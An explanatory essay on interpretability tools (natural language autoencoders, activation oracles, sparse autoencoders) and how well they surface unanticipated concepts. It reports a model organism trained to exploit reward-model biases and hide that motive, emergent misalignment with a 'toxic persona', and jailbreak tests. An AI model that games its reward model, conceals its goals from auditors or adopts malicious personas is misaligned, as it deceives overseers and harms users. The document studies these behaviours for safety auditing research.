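Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and recorded the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model later ended that line with "starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that a smaller Claude model represents possible rhymes at this point.

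The NLA's description of this activation mentions a short comic verse or children's rhyme, an animal that has snatched a carrot, and a joke whose punchline is probably that the animal is a rabbit. It also quotes lines of verse and a title that appear nowhere in the prompt, which the investigator can discard by checking them against the text. That leaves the rabbit, which the prompt doesn't mention but which appears repeatedly in the description.

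With an activation oracle, the investigator would put the same activation at a placeholder and ask a question about it. An investigator who already suspects that the model plans its rhymes could usefully ask, "What word will the next line end with?" Someone without that suspicion might ask, "What is this text about?", but the oracle could correctly answer "a carrot" without revealing the plan.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test the NLA's description. They edited the text to replace rabbits with mice, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the target's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about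 half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. The result is still decent evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, though adding a vector made from text about mice might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse".

### Asking a question or leaving the choice to the decoder

The NLA's advantage for open-ended discovery is that nobody has to think of a concept, such as the rabbit, in advance. But its description must fit in fewer than 500 tokens, so it mostly includes what helps reconstruct the activation. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular parts, one of length 10 for the genre of the text and one of length 1 for a suspicion that the conversation is a test. The squared length of the whole is 100 + 1 = 101. A description that conveys the genre perfectly but omits the suspicion misses only 1/101 of this, or about 1%. The verbalizer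 therefore gets very little reward for mentioning the suspicion and may well use its words for something else.

Faint concepts can strongly affect what a model does, as the Lakers feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. If a description leaves one out, the investigator can run the verbalizer again on the same activation, which gives a different description because the verbalizer samples its words at random. The concept may also appear in the description at the next token. The length limit is also useful, because the verbalizer could otherwise get an excellent reconstruction by copying out all the preceding text, which would tell the investigator nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on passages longer than the limit, which rules out a complete copy, though descriptions do sometimes quote the text.

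An oracle isn't limited by length in this way, and a question can direct it to a faint concept. But its answer depends on the question, including the wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10%. Karvonen and colleagues were able to use a very broad question by narrowing the input. They took a fine-tuned model's activations on a prompt requesting a joke about a barista and a physicist, and subtracted the original model's activations on the same prompt. They then gave the oracle only the difference and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The subtraction removes most of what the two models' activations have in common, so whatever the oracle describes is likely to be something that fine-tuning changed. This method requires an earlier version of the model to subtract.

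The two kinds of decoder are similar enough that one can be turned into the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers on the questions from Pan and colleagues, and the resulting oracles worked better than those trained on the questions alone. Training first on predicting the preceding tokens often did about as well and took less compute, so the NLA's reinforcement learning didn't add much for this purpose. After two or three million sequences of token prediction, though, some oracles responded to the questions on one test with attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) combines the approaches differently, first producing a text from the activation without using any question and then evaluating that text.

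### Decoders with a concept layer

With all of these decoders, an investigator can't see what in the activation led to a given sentence. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a sparse layer between the activation and the decoder. An encoder measures each activation against 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest. The decoder, adapted from a copy of the target model, receives only those 16 concepts for each token, along with a question. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to pick concepts that would be useful for answering many different questions.

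This encoder is much like an SAE's, but it is trained to produce concepts that help predict the text that follows rather than features that help rebuild the activation. Huang and colleagues cut web text into pieces of 48 tokens. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the first 32, and the encoder turns its activations on tokens 17 to 32 into concepts. The decoder then has to predict tokens 33 to 48 from those concepts. Afterward, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as marital status.

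On two user attributes held out of training, the design roughly matched a LatentQA-style decoder that received the whole activation, once pretraining reached 36 million tokens. It did poorly when the researchers replaced its encoder with a frozen SAE. So the narrow layer reduced performance only slightly here, as long as the encoder and decoder were trained together.

The concept layer lowered performance more in another experiment. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse to give) and asked what the assistant was thinking about. For requests disguised as a dream, the concept decoder revealed the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. For another kind of jailbreak, the decoder's rate more than tripled when they removed the concept layer and let the whole activation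 through, so the activation contained information that the 16 concepts left out. This loss resembles a coverage gap in an SAE, except that here the investigator can measure it by removing the layer.

Ordinary SAEs may be the better choice for somebody who wants to read the concepts themselves. The researchers added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim, to the target's activations. The concept decoder named them much more often than the LatentQA decoder did. But when the researchers looked up the 16 dictionary entries closest to each direction, the SAE's labels were relevant more often than the concept decoder's. Those labels come from top-activating examples and have the usual problems of that method. In one conversation where the target assumed a male user, the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which few investigators would read as a belief about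 gender.

The concept layer is most useful for checking an answer. Llama cites user safety when it refuses harmful requests, but when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. They treat this as independent support, but it is rather weak, because the same label also covers periods and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active on many prompts. Their other case is stronger. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and earlier researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. When asked which non-numerical concepts were involved, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were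 among the strongest in over 90% of cases.

### Decoders that label SAE features

A decoder can also label SAE features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this without giving the decoder any top-activating examples. They insert a feature's direction into a model's activations using nearly the same formula as the oracle's, with the direction scaled down to a fifth of the usual length. They then train the layers above that point to write the label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features, after another model has filtered out vague and poorly supported labels.

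A judge model scores the result by checking whether each new label agrees with the one in Neuronpedia, using only features that weren't in the training set. The last two columns use a stricter filter than training did. This type of SAE prioritizes low-numbered features in reconstruction.

| Model and training labels | Features that pass the training filter | Strict filter, low-numbered | Strict filter, whole dictionary |
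|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 24,000 | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 24,000 | 37.6% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 24,000 | 51.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

Each model size has its own SAE, so some of the difference between sizes may be due to the features. Most of the gain from training comes from the first 1,500 labels, which bring the largest model to 36.4% in the first column. The trained verbalizer also works on a smaller SAE for the same layer, with 64.4% agreement on the corresponding set. It can also label features from another Gemma 3 model after a linear transformation maps one model's activations to the other's. On features from the 4B model, it reached 32.8% this way, slightly below the verbalizer trained specifically for them.

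These scores measure agreement with labels that may themselves be wrong, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and the decoder's label is sometimes the better one. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activations are all on the word "forever", which is the label the decoder gave. The filter is a bigger worry for open-ended discovery, because in both training and testing it keeps only features whose top examples share a clear pattern and whose existing labels fit. Investigators most need help with features that existing labels describe badly, and the table does not show how well the decoder does on those.

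An NLA could also describe SAE directions, since its verbalizer accepts any vector of the right length. But it has trained only on whole activations, each of which mixes many directions, and a single direction may be too unlike them for the description to mean much. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature labeling to their oracle's training and found the results too mixed to justify the extra complexity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used the two tools together, checking whether the SAE features active on a token supported what the NLA had written about it. The features generally did, but the NLA's claims were often more specific than any feature, and these specific claims most need checking.

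## What counts as an unanticipated concept

Investigators can fail to anticipate a concept for several reasons, and the reason affects which tool can find it. They may know what to ask but not the answer, or they may never think of the question. The concept may also lack a name, so nobody could put the question into words.

### Answers, questions and names

Secret words are commonly used to test whether an auditor can find an unknown answer. The model hints at a word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo, but the auditor knows exactly what to ask.

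An unasked question is about something that is easy to describe but that nobody has a reason to look for. The Russian case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example.

An unnamed concept is a category that the model uses but that no common word or phrase fits. A commenter on a 2025 Google DeepMind post about SAEs invented the example of "schmarmful intent", which a model might represent instead of harmful intent as people understand it. The two might have a correlation of 0.98, but someone who treated them as the same would mispredict the model in cases where the two concepts differ.

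In principle, the tools can reach these cases as follows:

| What is unanticipated | SAE features | Activation oracle | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Yes, if the answer has a feature | Yes, by asking | Yes, if a description mentions it |
| Unasked question | Yes, if the feature ranks high enough for someone to read | Only if a broad question happens to elicit it | Yes, if a description mentions it |
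| Unnamed concept | Yes, but the label may hide it | Unlikely | Perhaps, in a roundabout description |

NLAs can find unknown answers. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions across twelve model organisms, although the NLAs had been trained only on the original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's, and the NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most organisms.

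SAEs have an advantage in theory for unnamed concepts, because their training doesn't involve words. Schmarmful intent could get its own feature, and its top-activating examples might include a few odd cases. But whoever labels the feature would probably ignore them and write "harmful intent". An NLA could describe the concept at length if that improved reconstruction, though its training favors ordinary wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may hold some information in a form it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. A decoder might miss the trigger, but a tool that works directly on the activations might detect it.

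The distinction between an unknown answer and an unasked question depends on what counts as a question. "What does the model represent at this token?" is too broad to be useful here, because every concept would answer it. A more useful question narrows the search, for instance with a test that a computer can apply to thousands of candidate concepts. Some of the strongest evidence for SAEs as discovery tools comes from studies that had such a test.

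### The argument for SAEs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, responded to a series of disappointing results for SAEs. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. The tasks on which SAEs lose to simpler methods start from a concept that somebody has already chosen.
2. Simpler methods have a built-in advantage on those tasks.
3. The tasks on which SAEs do well produce concepts that nobody chose beforehand.
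4. SAEs have a built-in advantage there, because they provide a list of precise candidate concepts and simpler methods are worse at this.
5. Errors in the list do limited damage, because investigators can check each candidate afterward.

They conclude that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts even if they are bad at acting on known ones.

The first premise rests on two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that SAE features added nothing to a classifier that could use the raw activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did, and that prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them. The second premise explains these losses. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than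 the activation it approximates, so it gives a classifier no information that the activation lacks. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

The third premise rests mainly on two studies. Movva and colleagues looked for what makes readers engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on vector representations of texts, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The other study, earlier work by Anthropic, examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes and adds numbers. When the model computed 36 + 59, one active feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Few people would have guessed that the model splits up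 addition this way.

That is a small base for a general claim, and the main study has the same five authors as the argument it supports. Both studies also began with something specific to explain, engagement in one and addition in the other. In the first, a computer used the engagement figures to discard nearly every feature before anyone read one. An auditor checking a new model for unspecified problems has no such figures. The argument therefore supports using SAEs to find unknown answers to a chosen question better than it supports using them to find problems nobody has thought to ask about. It doesn't cover unnamed concepts, because Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in ordinary language.

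The fourth premise compares SAEs only with the alternatives available in 2025. An NLA also found the planned "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, which Peng and colleagues use as an example of what SAEs can discover. For ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they shortened the paper's title to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, dropping the advice not to use SAEs on known concepts. The abstract no longer calls the separation between failures and successes clean, but it now calls SAEs "especially powerful" for discovery.

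### What the negative results show

The Google DeepMind post reported one of the failures that Peng and colleagues set out to explain. Its researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on types of jailbreak absent from the training data. A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect even on these. The best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers using several SAE features did nearly as well as the linear one on familiar prompts but generalized less well to the new ones, although the team had expected the opposite. The team lowered the priority of its SAE research.

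Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, and Samuel Marks, who had led the auditing game, then disagreed about what this showed. Nanda said that people had originally hoped SAEs would find "unknown unknowns", represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely into concepts. He thought the experiments tested crispness and completeness. He still found SAEs promising for finding unknown unknowns, but considered this a weaker claim on its own.

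Marks replied that the experiments didn't test crispness or completeness either. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than one using the whole activation. On this view, the experiments tested the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs.

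Nanda answered that the classifiers were only part of the evidence. SAEs had failed at other tasks and had known defects, such as missing features, and their few successes were contrived or "just in the domain of discovery". The size of the gap also suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. In the second case, the SAEs may have worked properly and found something closer to schmarmful intent. They would still be a poor choice for detecting harmful intent, but not necessarily for learning how the model represents it.

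The two also differ on how much discovery matters. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to unknown unknowns, and more to cases where an investigator can name a concept but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, one model might give the answer it believes is correct, while another gives the answer it believes the human considers correct. It may be hard to find examples where their answers differ. A simple classifier would then have no suitable training data, so the second premise of Peng and colleagues fails even though the concept is known.

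Neither position provides much evidence that SAEs succeed at discovery. In one small find reported in the post, SAE features showed the team that the harmful and harmless prompts in its dataset differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could have used formatting instead of intent. The team thinks it could have noticed this without SAEs, given more time. Another DeepMind researcher in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and questioned whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to activations.

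### Persona features

OpenAI researchers made a more substantial discovery while studying why narrow training can have broad effects. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

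They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using text from its original training. They then ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts known to bring out the misbehavior, and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased in the misaligned versions. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the 10 that caused the most misaligned replies without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. They interpreted these 10 features only after selecting them, using their top-activating examples, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

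The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", fired on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o had learned to simulate such characters from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened these characters because a villain or a cynic is likely to give bad advice, and the model took on the rest of their behavior as well.

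The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the sample. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though measured misalignment was still zero. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

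This is good evidence that SAEs can supply an unknown answer. The sarcasm features come closest to answering an unasked question, since someone investigating malicious advice might well suspect an evil character but would be less likely to suspect a sarcastic one. But the audit was relatively easy, as Wang and colleagues point out. They already knew about the misbehavior, had prompts that triggered it, and could measure it automatically, so they could reduce 2.1 million features to 10 before interpreting any. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the features responsible were likely to be among those that changed most.

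Wang and colleagues partly tested a search without these advantages by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An investigator might have found them by reading 100 sets of examples, but would then have had to guess which features mattered, because selecting features by steering requires a measure of the misbehavior. They say they don't know how well an unsupervised version of that selection step would perform.

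### The argument for unprompted descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are better suited to discovery than SAEs or oracles. An SAE limits an investigator to weighted sums of entries in a fixed dictionary, which may have gaps, and someone must then interpret the entries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, likewise says that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". An NLA can combine ordinary words into a claim that has no dictionary entry, such as that a person writing in English is a native Russian speaker.

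The researchers give unprompted descriptions more weight as evidence because a question can lead an oracle to produce a guess. For example, when they asked one of their own oracles about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" 90% of the time when the model represents the user as Russian, and 30% of the time when it doesn't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the model has this representation by 3. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian 40% of the time when the representation is present and 1% of the time when it isn't. A mention then multiplies the odds by 40. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, they become 3 to 100 after the oracle's "yes" and 40 to 100 after the NLA's mention.

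With the same numbers, a negative result is stronger evidence when it comes from the oracle. A "no" from the oracle reduces the odds to about a seventh of what they were (10% divided by 70%), while a description that doesn't mention Russian reduces them only to about three-fifths (60% divided by 99%). Unprompted text is therefore more useful for suggesting that a concept may be present than for ruling it out.

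To estimate how often the NLA mentioned a language for no reason in the language-switching case, the researchers counted the references to languages in its descriptions for all five transcripts. References to foreign languages other than that of the eventual reply stayed near zero, so the descriptions weren't mentioning languages at random.

The NLA's output suggested what the model believed, but the researchers had to work out why. They suspected that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies, because a model trained on such data could learn to detect signs of a user's real native language. They later found faulty data that supported this explanation.

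The case shows that an NLA can lead an inspector to a question they hadn't thought to ask, but it doesn't show that an SAE would have failed to do the same. "Russian" is a common concept that a large dictionary would very likely include, and an inspector who saw the feature active throughout an English prompt might have had the same idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report trying this. The replies alone might have made someone suspect a translation error, but they wouldn't have shown that the model had settled on a language so early.

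In another case from the same work, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem even though its calculations gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized mislabeled problems, and they used the NLA to investigate. Since they already had a specific question, an oracle could have served the same purpose.

### How training shapes what each tool finds

An NLA's descriptions are unprompted only in the sense that nobody asks about a particular concept. The NLA's warm start influences what sort of thing they mention, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests how long this influence lasts. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after altering the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one run, every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within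 the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. Mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

In a third run, they asked Claude to write false summaries. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one (FVE 0.68 versus 0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to remove material that doesn't help reconstruction, but it hardly corrects false claims that help reconstruction. The truth of an NLA's claims appears to depend heavily on the warm start. The normal NLA in this study was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the results may not apply fully to larger models.

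These experiments added things to the summaries. For discovery, it matters more whether an NLA can report a kind of concept that its summaries left out. The Russian case is mildly encouraging, because about 95% of that NLA's training text resembled ordinary web text rather than conversations, and the summary prompt didn't mention beliefs about a user.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an English essay's writer, a blogger's age group and the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently contained knowledge that the model couldn't or wouldn't report directly. But as the NLA's training continued, its descriptions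 less often included information about a book's period or the methods the model used to solve math problems, even though reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more may displace details that are more useful to an auditor. Training an NLA for longer could therefore make it worse at finding some unexpected concepts.

An SAE gets its bias from its training text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, such as that no feature is active only when some other feature is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar. The Google DeepMind team saw a practical effect of this. When they trained their SAEs further on real chat conversations, the best single feature became better at detecting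 harmful intent.

Rare concepts can lack features in image models too. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE had no feature for birds with purple undersides. Which concepts get features also depends partly on chance. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same SAE twice on the same data might produce different concepts. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in one trained SAE might have found something in another.

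### Finding the same things from outputs

Both arguments assume that investigators need to read activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviors without doing so. They had a language model look through another model's replies for anything odd, then edit the prompts to find the cause. It noticed that Gemma 3 27B misread a short program for generating random numbers, whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". The error appeared in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed "a" and "b". Nobody had thought to ask about this error beforehand, so outputs alone can be enough to find something unanticipated.

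Karvonen and colleagues also gave a second agent the transcripts and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Access to an oracle, an NLA or an SAE didn't improve its predictions. This tested known questions, so it doesn't show how well the tools work for discovery. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. As in the Russian case, investigators who use these tools for discovery will probably have to supply the causal explanation themselves.

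In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE with a plain language model. They gave 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of a model and collected the replies. In the plain method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarize each group. In the SAE method, they fed the same replies to a third model and looked for SAE features that were active more often on one version's replies than on the other's. They checked the resulting claims on 500 new prompts.

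The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences on new prompts, and language model judges rated their claims about equally interesting. The plain method's claims were more abstract. For example, when a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the plain method described tables that organize information, while the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, only the plain method detected that the average reply had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at detecting specific symbols and formats, such as mathematical notation.

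These results weaken the claim that simpler methods can't produce good lists of candidate concepts. They are weaker evidence about SAEs applied to a target model's own activations, because the SAE here was applied to another model's activations as that model read the finished replies. The Qwen model is a case of emergent misalignment, like OpenAI's, but neither method is reported to have found a toxic or sarcastic persona in it. The plain method found unethical and dangerous advice, and the SAE method found oversimplified and overconfident solutions. Both findings describe the model's behavior rather than what might cause it. Outputs can sometimes reveal more, though. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which anyone could read without an SAE.

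Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is female. Both methods missed this assumption, though they detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated the assumption in the collected replies, so no method that compares only those replies could have found it. They think a method with access to the model's internals plausibly could have.

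## Finding an abstract concept behind separate behaviors

A hidden assumption can also produce several habits that seem unrelated. A chatbot might add chocolate to every recipe, write that July has 31.0 days, and avoid telling sick people to see a doctor. All three could come from a single belief that its training rewarded them, though none of its replies mention that belief. Here, an abstract concept is one that explains several behaviors without appearing in any of them. Investigators who list the habits but miss the concept can correct each habit and still be unable to predict the next one.

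An abstract concept behind separate behaviors is hard to find with either kind of tool. When a model writes a recipe, an SAE's strongest features probably concern food, and an NLA gets most of its reward for describing food. The abstract concept has to be present in the activation, and the tool has to express it despite everything else the activation represents.

### One motive behind 52 biases

The most direct test uses a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, the model organism from the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran. Its hidden goal is to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that grades a chatbot's replies during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is trained on people's ratings and then used in place of human raters. A reward model is biased if it gives high scores to things people don't want.

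Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages in the organism's training. The first added invented documents to its pretraining text. These discussed a nonexistent paper by an Oxford research group, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as penalizing replies that recommend seeing a doctor. The second stage used example conversations and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

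The five remaining biases help show whether such a model has learned a general motive or a collection of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built an open copy of the organism from Llama 3.3 70B and held back five biases in the same way. When they trained it to prefer replies that exploited more biases, it also exploited the held-out biases more often. When they trained it to imitate the high-scoring replies instead, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their data filtering caused the drop. Still, the comparison shows that two models can share many visible habits but differ in how far those habits generalize.

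Another test used biases that appeared in neither model's training. The researchers showed each model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Over the Haiku organism's training, the gap between how often it catered to reward models and to anyone else grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama copy showed a small change, well within the uncertainty. So the Haiku organism seems to have learned something like "do what reward models like", though 11 points is a modest effect.

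### The 2025 auditing agents

Anthropic automated the game in 2025 with an investigator agent that could chat with the target, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, the agent identified the hidden motive in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. In one example, it used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the target's behavior. The observation was correct, but an agent that stops after finding one habit fails to identify the motive behind it.

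Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The gain may come just from more attempts. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, four runs will include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling still requires recognizing the right answer, which is not trivial when most runs have settled on a wrong one. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the agent may succeed less often on a model its designers had never seen.

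Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning, but how much the SAE helped depended on its own training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on a corpus without them. The absence of those documents seems to explain the failure.

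It also casts doubt on the successes. For a feature about reward-model bias, the top-activating examples could be the invented documents themselves. The SAE would then be an indirect way to search for incriminating data. In a real audit, there might be very little such data, or the model might have inferred the concept from many documents that never state it.

### An audit without the incriminating documents

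Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. Both read the same layer, just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The researchers started the NLA from a copy of the organism, as they would when auditing a model before release.

They first tried the NLA on nine prompts, some general ("What is your hidden goal?") and some designed to bring out a habit, such as a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. They read the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written any reply. Terms related to reward-model bias became more common in the descriptions as the NLA trained, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, even for the general prompts.

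For the audit itself, the investigator agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original auditing game. It had to identify the root cause of the target's misbehavior and as many of the resulting behaviors as it could. The researchers varied which tools it had and how much of the target's training data it could search:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
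|---|---|---|
| None | Found the root cause more often | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit over search alone | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Found the root cause more often | No reliable gain |

Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time and those without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is at least a fourfold improvement, but about six in seven runs with the NLA still failed. The similarity to the 13% from 2025 is a coincidence, because the two experiments used different auditors, grading and access to data.

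In a typical successful run without training data, the agent gets the target to show a habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then reads NLA descriptions across the reply. Some of them describe the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Agents with the SAE found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the general concept. An agent that sees only the chocolate feature learns little more than it could by asking for a few recipes.

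Agents that could search the pretraining text did well without either tool. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the researchers considered the NLA almost a distraction. Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also search the data from later stages of training. They seemed to assume that misbehavior comes from those stages and mostly looked there. In this game, success depended heavily on where the agent looked, and an NLA was useful mainly when the agent couldn't look in the right place or didn't think to.

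The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of behaviors the agents found. It mostly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause. Comparing the model's outputs with those of an earlier version may work better for listing the habits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its original on the same ordinary text, subtracts one model's next-token scores from the other's at each position, and counts which tokens fine-tuning raises most often. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. Some habits appear only in certain languages, so multilingual text can reveal more. But the method needs the earlier version, and a list of tokens doesn't explain why the habits go together.

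### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The main doubt about the NLA's success is whether the concept came from the activation or from the NLA's own weights. The researchers initialized the NLA from the organism, so its weights already contained what the organism had learned from the invented documents. Suppose the activation contains only "a recipe with an odd ingredient, chocolate". A verbalizer trained on documents about the Oxford study could add that this is a known reward-model bias. The description would be correct, but the concept would not have come from the activation. The same doubt applies to other kinds of decoders built from an already altered model.

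Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that decoders can behave this way. They trained a target model on facts about imaginary people, such as each person's country and favorite food, with made-up names for the countries and foods. Decoders that hadn't been trained on these facts got every question wrong, although the target could answer them. The researchers then trained a decoder on the same kind of facts, and also with Pan and colleagues' question-and-answer method. Averaged over six attributes, it answered correctly about 24% of the time.

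They also tried the reverse, giving this decoder activations from a target that had never learned the facts. If the decoder was reporting the target's knowledge, it should have scored zero, but it was right about 27% of the time. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the decoder did no worse when the target hadn't learned the facts.

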